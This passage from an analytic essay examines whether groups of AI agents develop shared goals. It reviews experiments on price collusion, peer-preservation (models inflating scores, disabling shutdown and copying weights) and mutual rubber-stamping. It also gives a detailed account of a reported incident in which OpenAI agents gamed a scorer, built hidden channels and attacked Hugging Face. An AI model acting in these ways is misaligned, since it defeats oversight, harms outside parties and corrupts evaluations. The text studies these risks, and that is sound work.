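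Starting every agent at the competitive price would help distinguish agents that want high prices, which should then raise them, from agents that merely stop adjusting, which should stay there. Models that reason more may also behave differently from Lee's, since Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level even when GPT-5.2 used a high level of reasoning.

### Alliances, majorities and experts

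In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 15 small settings, each to test for a different kind of group failure. In one, three sellers with costs of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could message one another publicly. The seller with the lowest price got all the sales. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions and in none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns. When the prompt gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality as well, it happened in three of five.

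The baseline is the theoretical prediction that sellers will undercut one another until prices are close to cost. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human sellers, who don't always cut prices that far either. With only five runs per prompt, chance could easily explain a difference between one run and three.

Their experiment on sharing a computer gives clearer evidence of the agents' goals. Agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. After its first stage, A did this in four of six runs, always for C, and C did it for A in four runs. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B couldn't finish.

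In some of its explanations, A mentioned "creating an ally", and C wrote that returning the favour would strengthen the alliance. At other times, A wrote that it only wanted to unsettle its competitors. When A and C both wanted the alliance, they shared a goal that B did not hold.

At most two of the three agents could finish, because each job took ten hours, only 20 hours were available at the lower price, and no agent could afford the second stage at the higher price. If nobody had used their power to change the queue, all three would have completed the first stage by hour 18 and none would have completed the second. Huang and colleagues treat B's exclusion as a failure. The alliance was unfair to B, but it got two more jobs done than the ordinary queue would have.

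In a third setting, a group failed at something all its members wanted. Three agents had to divide the steps of a project, knowing that it would fail if any step went unclaimed. When two of the three steps offered little reward for the time they took, at least one went unclaimed in all three runs. Each agent held out for another to take those steps.

Other experiments examined how groups reach a verdict. In one, seven agents found popular reports of a false news story, and three found more reliable evidence against it. A summarising agent wrongly declared the story true in six of ten runs. The experiment gave most of the agents misleading evidence, so the result shows that a majority can outweigh better evidence, but not that the group had a goal of believing the story.

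In another experiment, a moderator chose between two ways of fixing a phone. Its instructions inclined it towards the one that most of the other agents opposed, but it ended up siding with the majority in three of four runs in one version and all four in another. The majority was right in the first version, so siding with it was not always a mistake.

Huang and colleagues' test of deference to authority has the best control. Five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second recommended the correct treatment, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. In ten runs where nobody drew attention to the third agent's experience, the final plan was always correct. In ten more, the prompts for the last two agents described the third as highly experienced and also warned that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong every time.

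The conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, says that failures of this kind "cannot be reduced to individual agents". The medical experiment doesn't establish this. The outcome depended on a sentence about experience in the prompts of two agents, and either of them might have made the same mistake alone. Giving a single agent both recommendations, with and without that sentence, would test this.

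### Partners that let each other off

The alliance between A and C served both agents' interests. Agents that kept helping each other after they stopped benefiting would be stronger evidence of a common goal. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of the partner's actions. But the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. The agents earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it.

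After both agents in a pair had accepted each other's work in the same round twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted, using 15 histories for each model.

| What happened next | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
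| Agents lost 10 points for each breach and learned why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stopped, and a new agent replaced one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards did not accept each other's work at all. The rewards therefore started the behaviour, but it could continue without them. This looks like the persistence one would expect from a goal.

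The two agents behaved differently, which the last row doesn't show. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, while the agent that stayed still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Cahyono describes the behaviour as a convention, but a convention wouldn't explain why these agents often continued when their partner did not. Convention may play some part, since two of the three models accepted unverified work less often with the new partner. But the behaviour seems to be mostly a habit that each agent keeps in its own memory.

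In a further test, Cahyono planted errors in one partner's work and let the agents send complete logs. Agents that had been accepting everything now accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They had relied on summaries out of habit, not to protect their partners from rejection.

In other experiments, models do protect each other. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave a model tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. One task was to grade the other model's poor results, knowing that a low score would mean shutdown. Another was to clear files from a server that held the other model's weights. The model also learned how well the two had worked together. The researchers did not instruct it to protect the other model.

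All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected other models from shutdown. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown settings or copied weights to another server, and in one condition the rate reached 99%. They protected even uncooperative models, though they did more for cooperative ones. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, found broadly the same effects, although some of the rates differed considerably. It also tested a version in which the other model was replaced by a human employee who would lose their job, and the results did not differ significantly in the models tested. A reluctance to harm colleagues therefore explains the behaviour better than loyalty among AI systems does. When two Kimi models broke their instructions in this way, their reasoning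 usually mentioned the conflict and gave reasons for going ahead.

The model that acts on this goal holds it, so the goal is not emergent in the sense used here, even though nobody assigned it. These experiments also don't involve an active group, since the colleague appears only in files or messages. If every agent in a group had the same tendency, however, the group might resist the removal of any of its members. That would be a shared goal that no designer had chosen, and testing a single agent could reveal it in advance.

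### Teams that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. Testing only a single agent would have been less informative about how the teams behaved. Most of the researchers were at the AI company Anthropic. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client whose request created a temptation to cause harm. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, the client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and increase its profits. A real lender had done this through discriminatory lending.

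In the consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails. The single agent received a list of the same roles, along with instructions to simulate a discussion between them. Another language model then scored the proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

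In two other tasks, teams wrote software whose results the researchers could measure directly. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average across all 12 tasks, teams did better for the business and worse on ethics.

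Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how teams divide their work. An agent with a narrow task, such as estimating savings, may never consider an ethical limit that applies to the whole project. Agents that objected had little effect. When one refused to contribute to a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. Adding reviewers didn't eliminate the difference.

A team that works around a member that refuses shows a limited form of the persistence that suggests a goal. But the team is pursuing a profitable proposal, which is what the client asked for. The researchers could test whether a team also had a harmful goal of its own by giving true news stories as many views as false ones. If the team then stopped recommending false stories, it had recommended them only to get more views.

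The experiment therefore shows that a group of well-behaved agents can pursue an assigned goal less ethically than one agent would. Shen and colleagues don't claim that this happens with every model or every task. For someone harmed by the bank's lending, it would make little difference whether the harm was the team's goal or a side effect.

### The AI Village

In all these experiments, researchers chose the task and could run it again. The AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, is much less controlled. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents working there for eight hours a day. They run on models from several companies, and each has its own computer and memory file. They share a group chat and usually receive a common goal, such as reducing global poverty, to pursue for one to three weeks.

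The agents once learned that they could ask humans to do tasks in the physical world. One suggested a work of art visible from space, and another scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the others had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule covering 24 time zones. Each addition followed from the last, and the project became far too large to carry out.

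Something similar happened with Heifer International, a charity that had politely turned down the agents' online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded its reply as evidence that the tool was useful, kept this version in memory and repeated it to other organisations. Eventually they claimed that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

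The claim became exaggerated in a way that helped the campaign, but that doesn't mean the group aimed to deceive anyone. When an agent's memory file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version, which can leave out the doubts that came with a conclusion. Other agents then build on that conclusion. If the project's staff could restore the charity's actual reply to every memory file and rerun the campaign, they could see whether the exaggeration returned.

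The agents have also resisted correction. They once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and rejected the humans' explanation that they had imagined it. A history of the Village later described the rejection as a decision to trust their collective experience. A group that wanted to protect its shared beliefs might behave this way, but so might agents that each gave more weight to a long record of the search than to one message from a human.

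Kozobarich chose these episodes because they were revealing, so they can't show how often such things happen. There was also no single agent given the same assignments for comparison. The episodes are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses that controlled experiments could test.

The table sets out what each study found about its members' aims.

| Study | Instructions to members | What the group produced | Did any member state that aim? | Simpler explanation that remains |
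|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Maximise your firm's long-run profit | Prices above the competitive level | Rarely, in plans to avoid price wars | Each agent protects its own profit |
| Lee | Maximise your firm's long-run profit | High prices with Claude and Gemini, upward drift with GPT | Often with Claude and Gemini, almost never with GPT | High opening prices, little adjustment and copying |
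| Huang and colleagues | Earn the most, or reach a good decision, depending on the setting | Some high prices, alliances and wrong verdicts | Yes, for the alliances | Self-interest, misleading evidence and prompts that praise an expert |
| Cahyono | Earn points while following the rules | Mutual acceptance of unverified work | Some DeepSeek and Gemini pairs agreed on it openly | A habit kept in each agent's memory |
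| Potter and colleagues | Complete a grading or file task | Protection of another model (by one agent, not a group) | Yes, in the Kimi reasoning examined in the replication | Reluctance to harm a colleague |
| Shen and colleagues | Meet a client's or product's business goal | Better business results and less ethical work | The business goal was explicit | Narrow roles and exclusion of agents that refuse |
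| Kozobarich | Pursue a common goal, such as reducing poverty | Oversized projects and false claims | No such statement in the episodes described | Agents build on one another's text and lose the doubts |

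## The 2026 case of OpenAI agents that organised themselves

Researchers designed most of the settings described so far, and even the AI Village gave its agents a common goal. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI formed a group, although the company had meant each of them to work alone on a security test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to.

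Two detailed accounts appeared on the same day in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gives its own view in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report accompanies it.

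### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness that the agent has to use to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

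Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if they had a larger reasoning budget, which gave them longer to look for another way to pass.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task couldn't be solved as intended. It had noticed signs of other agents on a service they all used, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board.

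The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. However, some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. The agents therefore looked for one way to get past the scorer that would help all of them, whatever their task.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it, and their days of further work gained them nothing. Someone who judged their goals only by the results might have doubted that they wanted to pass. Their behaviour makes sense only given what they believed, as with the agent that walked through a grid using an inaccurate map.

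On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became the group's main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The group also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan.

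The attack on Hugging Face began as a side task. PHASEONE10841 had seen a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records, and it asked whether anyone had an account. Other agents took up the search. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

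At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

### Who read the transcripts

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could look for motives as well as actions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. But many were millions of words long, and the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

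Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its motives look better or the group's teamwork look more impressive.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the quotations in their report are paraphrases. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, although the company's shorter account quotes some.

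The most direct evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. The analysis agents listed every reason that each of them gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain tools or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
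| To see what might turn up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it was part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help peers or strengthen the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications, so the large gap between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Did the agents arrive with a common goal?

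Nearly all the agents wanted to pass the test, which explains much of their behaviour. At first their goals were similar but separate, because each agent had its own task to pass. Searching for a general way past the scorer gave them a common project. Even an agent that cared only about its own score would have had a reason to want that project to succeed.

A selfish agent would have had much less reason to do the work, because it could have left it to the hundreds of others, as agents did in Huang and colleagues' experiment with a shared project. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. They found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help, but agents mostly gave away what they had discovered.

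Some agents also put their own tasks at risk. The group wanted to run tests that could end the run of any agent that carried them out. In one early case, an agent volunteered for such a test, said it would report back and sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the test. Later, the coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers. They looked for agents that had little budget left, or that expected to fail anyway because the record of their work showed they had seen the flag too early.

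These volunteers often gave up very little. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But it still had a very large budget and had worried about losing its chance. Another agent promised to run a risky test, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The agent wrote that its gut was against running the test but that fairness required it. It apparently ran the test, though the investigators couldn't confirm this.

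However, the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment decided against it in its own run. It set up the experiment but removed it minutes before finishing, because it estimated a more than 10% chance of ruining its task for a small gain in knowledge, and it still cared about its own score. The agents generally seem to have helped more readily when they had less to lose by it, as one would expect if they cared about both their own tasks and their peers.

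They may also have brought the second concern with them from training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, some agents that were supposed to work alone found unofficial ways to exchange information, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, unauthorised communication didn't become more common overall, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

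This would also explain why the board came back. Agents had built an earlier one in May, and OpenAI unknowingly erased it when it rebuilt the service on 6 July. Two days later, agents built a new one. They couldn't read the old board, but they came from the same training and faced the same sort of problem, so they had the same idea, even though the board's return looks like the persistence of a group goal.

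### Did they take up goals from one another?

OpenAI believes that its agents organised themselves, and lists this as one of four causes of the incident, together with cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and unauthorised communication. In its clearest example, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped on the grounds that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

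Others followed the majority without being told to. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also sought permission from the board. One that wanted to email the owner of a dataset asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did.

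The coordinator did not fully control the group. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and it did not lead the attack. But its own situation affected what others worked on. It had seen the flag early, so it needed a way to change the record of its work. It devoted over 15% of its assignments to methods for doing this, a larger share than those methods received on the board as a whole. To that extent, the group's priorities were a compromise in which one member had extra influence.

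The agents often picked up a plan from one another rather than a goal. We can infer from the table that at least 22 of the 25 agents that joined the attack as part of an assignment or division of labour also hoped to learn about the scorer. So did at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help their peers. For these agents, the attack served an aim they already had. The coordinator, too, seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers had found no connection to the test, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

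The agents that stopped working on their own tasks provide better evidence of a new goal. OpenAI found that some no longer considered what would help them pass, and instead gathered access, information and credentials for the collective. One wrote that its task had been a security challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". If these agents had come to want to strengthen the collective for its own sake, they had acquired a shared goal that no designer assigned. The goal would not be emergent, because the members held it and wrote about it.

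Some agents that read the board objected to the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely changed what agents did. Still, the refusals show that the messages didn't determine how agents responded, since nearly all the agents were copies of the same model.

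To separate the influence of peers from the agents' existing tendencies, researchers could give a single agent a simulated message board. Some messages would ask for help getting past a scorer, and others would ask for help with something that couldn't affect the agent's score. An agent whose only goal was to pass would ignore the second kind. An agent that helped with both might just have a general habit of helping, so the researchers would then remove the messages. If the agent kept pursuing the aim unrelated to its score, it would have adopted that aim as its own.

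Neither investigation ran such a test, and outsiders can't run it on the model responsible, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks it would also help to remove parts of a model's training data and see how its behaviour changes. That could show how much of the cooperation came from training that rewarded it.

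After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, so what each agent is told at the start matters a great deal. But the evaluation didn't rerun the group without its message board or with a different coordinator, so it provides little evidence about how much the agents influenced one another.

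### Did the group pursue something that none of them had in view?

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been a goal that the agents involved held by the time it happened, although no agent had it in mind when the board began. It developed from a question about accounts, a search that other agents took up, and a discovery that drew in hundreds more. No agent planned the whole sequence, but those involved at each stage knew what they were doing and gave reasons for it.

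There is also little sign that the group tried to keep the attack going for its own sake. When Hugging Face cut off the last agents, one decided to wait and another told the board that this line of work was dead. This is weak evidence, since few agents were left and the period the investigators studied ended that day.

A better candidate is the survival of the group, which Hammond and colleagues had suggested as a possible collective goal in 2025. Several developments helped the board outlast its members. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor. Agents set up personal mailboxes when the main list became too long to read. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

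The agents explained each of these steps by an immediate problem, such as a list that was too long or a message that might be forged. In the explanations that Wijk and colleagues quote, no agent mentions keeping the group in existence. The agents could have given the same explanations whether the group had an emergent goal or they were only doing ordinary maintenance. People usually repair a shared road because they want to drive on it, and the board was useful to nearly every agent that worked on it. A way to distinguish the two possibilities would be to see what the agents did once the board stopped being useful. For example, OpenAI could have told them on 10 July that handing in the flag was enough. If they had then submitted their flags and left, that would show they had maintained the board only as a means of passing, but if they had gone on improving it and recruiting newcomers, its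 survival would have needed another explanation.

The group did have abilities that its members lacked. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of the same kind probably couldn't have reached alone. When an experiment ends the run of the agent conducting it, for instance, other agents in the group can still read the result. They add that the group had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and that some of its elaborate coordination may have been a distraction.

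The agents also got in one another's way. One team complained that another team's machines were blocking its queue and that the other team had ignored its requests to pause. One agent asked everyone to leave a file alone, then found that somebody had overwritten it. Another announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. These conflicts don't prove that the group had no goals, since a divided company can still have them. But they make a single goal less useful for predicting the group's behaviour, because the outcome often depended on which agent acted first.

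The transcripts can't settle whether the group had a goal that none of its agents held, because an outcome that no agent considered won't appear in any agent's reasoning. The investigators mostly classified what agents said and did. They did not look for an outcome that kept recurring after it was blocked and that the agents' own aims couldn't explain. A hidden group goal is therefore possible, but nothing in either account needs one to explain it.

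### Tribe, swarm or ordinary security failure

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, as ants do when they follow a scent, without a leader or common script. He says human groups became more powerful in three steps. First, people copied their peers, which produced norms. Then they emulated prestigious members, which produced shared ideals and a willingness to sacrifice. Finally, they kept up traditions, which gave the group institutions that outlived its members. Morris thinks the agents went through the same steps in a few days, moving from rules about holds and vetoes to risky experiments and signed messages.

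Some details fit this well. One agent copied the idea of a mailbox after looking at another's. Another agent consulted a precedent, which ants don't do. It wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an absent teammate, so it looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited in case anyone vetoed the change.

Other details fit less well. Morris says swarms are easy to mislead because members follow their neighbours, but the agent that dropped its objections when it read "GO" was misled in much the same way. Only 19 agents had published keys for signing messages by the end of 13 July, and they had signed 429 messages in total. Morris also compares the agents' attempts to alter their records with the way communities manage their reputations, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom thought about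 human readers. Unlike any human tribe, the group consisted almost entirely of copies of one individual, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents immediately understood messages that seem far too short to make sense.

If Morris is right, the agents took up goals from one another, because members of a tribe learn its ideals and adopt them. His view doesn't support the claim that the group had a goal none of them held. *AI: the swarm is here* treats the same incident as an example of a swarm, but it uses "swarm" to mean coordinated agents that operate with little human oversight, which could also describe Morris's tribe. For List, calling the group a tribe or a swarm would not settle whether it was an agent, since that depends on how it was organised.

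The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read post about the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", with a conspiracy, sacrifices and deaths. Sceptics object to this vocabulary. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that neither investigation mentions civilizations, and criticises Patel for speculating about what the agents felt. Newport, a computer scientist, replies to the same post in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* and remarks that people find a swarm "somehow scarier" than a single system.

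Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* contrasts such stories with the view of security experts who see an ordinary failure caused by poorly isolated software and a careless test. That view explains how the agents could reach one another and Hugging Face, but not why some of them spent the end of their runs on experiments that could only help others. We can take that behaviour seriously without supposing that the agents felt anything, because "sacrifice" here need only mean that an agent gave up a chance of passing.

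In *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) shares the unease about humanising language but thinks it shouldn't distract from what happened. The interaction of hundreds of agents may have made possible an attack that each would have been unlikely to manage alone. This claim is about the group's capabilities, and the incident can be alarming even if the group had no goal of its own. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

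Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, warn that agents that each behave well can still behave badly as a group. The July incident is a poor example of this danger, because many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. Testing a single agent with an impossible task and a few messages from supposed peers might have revealed the problem in advance.

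## Testing whether a group behaves like a single agent

A goal that none of the July agents considered would not have appeared in their reasoning, but it might have shown in how the group responded when circumstances changed. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond base a test on this idea in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They model a group twice, once with all its members and once as a single decision-maker pursuing a goal. They count the group as one agent if the second model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system.

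Like Dennett and Tollefsen, they judge whether a group has a goal by how well that goal predicts what the group does. The members don't need to share any intentions, and nothing inside the group has to represent the goal.

### Changing what actions lead to

The test builds on earlier work about single agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

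Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse should choose right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse should choose left. A more revealing change is to keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. The mouse should then choose left to reach the cheese, and a mouse that only had a habit of going right would usually miss it.

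Another experiment distinguishes ends from means. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

These experiments work only if the mouse can find out about the change, for instance over repeated trials. A thermostat can't, so if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The same goes for many AI systems that stop learning after training. A language model can still adapt to a change it reads about in its instructions or files, so anyone testing a group of them has to make sure that this information reaches them.

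### Two models of the same pair

Jørgensen and colleagues represent groups as causal games, which are diagrams of decisions and their consequences. Squares stand for decisions, circles for events that nobody chooses, and diamonds for what each member wants. Arrows show what affects what. Each shape has a rule, such as how likely the mouse is to slip. An intervention changes one or more of these rules, and the decision-makers may then change their own rules.

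They apply this to an actor-critic system, a common design for AI that learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's goal is to maximize the predicted reward, while the critic's goal is to make its prediction as close as possible to the actual reward. Neither has the goal of making the actual reward high.

The detailed diagram has one square for the actor and one for the critic. An arrow runs from the actor's square to a circle for the resulting state of the world, and another runs from there to a circle for the reward. Arrows from both squares lead to a diamond for the predicted reward of the chosen action, and the actor's goal is to maximize this prediction. Arrows from the predicted and actual rewards lead to a second diamond for the prediction's accuracy, which is the critic's goal. The simple diagram has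 only one square, for the action. An arrow runs from it to the state and another from the state to the reward, which the single decision-maker's goal is to maximize.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both give the same answers about interventions. To check this, one needs a translation of outcomes, τ, and a translation of interventions, ω. If V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model, V* for those in the simple model and y for an intervention, the condition is

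P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and applying it to the simple model.

Suppose there are two actions and two states, each labelled 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic predicts a reward of (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ for action 0 and (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁ for action 1. With s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, these predictions are 0.26 and 0.66.

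| | Prediction for action 0 | Prediction for action 1 | Actor's choice | Choice of a single agent that wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| The states swap rewards | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| The actions swap effects | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree because the critic's predictions are the true expected rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the four numbers. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the simple diagram but hadn't shown that it was valid. This matters for safety because the simple diagram shows why the pair influences the state of the world. The usual method for reading incentives off such diagrams, applied to the parts, suggests that neither has any incentive to do so.

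However, the proof covers only changes to the world and to the action, not changes to the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, which a single agent that wanted reward would not do.

The formal model also gives the critic accurate predictions for both actions, although its accuracy score depends only on the action taken. Suppose the critic instead correctly predicts 0.26 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.10 for action 1. The actor will choose action 0, so the mistake won't lower the critic's score. Neither part has an incentive to change, even though action 1 is better. Engineers usually avoid this by making the actor occasionally try other actions.

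### Is reward a goal that no member holds?

In this example the pair pursues something that neither member wants. It even violates the indifference version of the Pareto condition, the weaker requirement that Harsanyi used. If the critic predicts 0.5, both members are indifferent between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, because the actor gets 0.5 either way and the critic is wrong by the same amount. But the pair, modelled as a single agent, prefers 1. No weighted sum of the two members' utilities could produce this preference.

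The example shows that a goal can belong to a whole without belonging to any part, and that calculation can demonstrate this. But reward is not an emergent goal here, because engineers designed the pair to earn it, and one member, the critic, does nothing but predict it. The two parts also belong to a single learning program and are much simpler than the AI agents in a pharmacy group.

Conversely, members with the same goal may fail to act as one agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each get 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. They can get stuck on option 0, as the pharmacy agents could with the worse file format. A single agent controlling both choices would pick option 1. The pair does count as a single agent if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. So whether a group counts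 as a single agent can depend on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

The test may be too easy to pass in other cases. The traffic on Pigou's two roads, a potential game, would probably count as one agent that minimises Φ, although it only behaves as if Φ were its objective. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a group has a goal, but not proof.

### Countries as single agents

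Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the test where a single-agent model might be only approximately right. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. If country c pollutes by q and all the countries together by Q, citizen i of that country gets

aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ².

The first two terms represent the country's benefit from its own pollution, and the third represents the harm from the world's pollution. The benefit rises up to a point and then falls as the country pollutes more. The interventions lowered aᵢ by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

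The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how changes in citizens' preferences affect their country's preferences. They then tested its forecasts on 500 new interventions against a baseline forecast that the interventions would have no effect.

| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | Median voting | Random dictator |
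|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |
| Error of the single-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |

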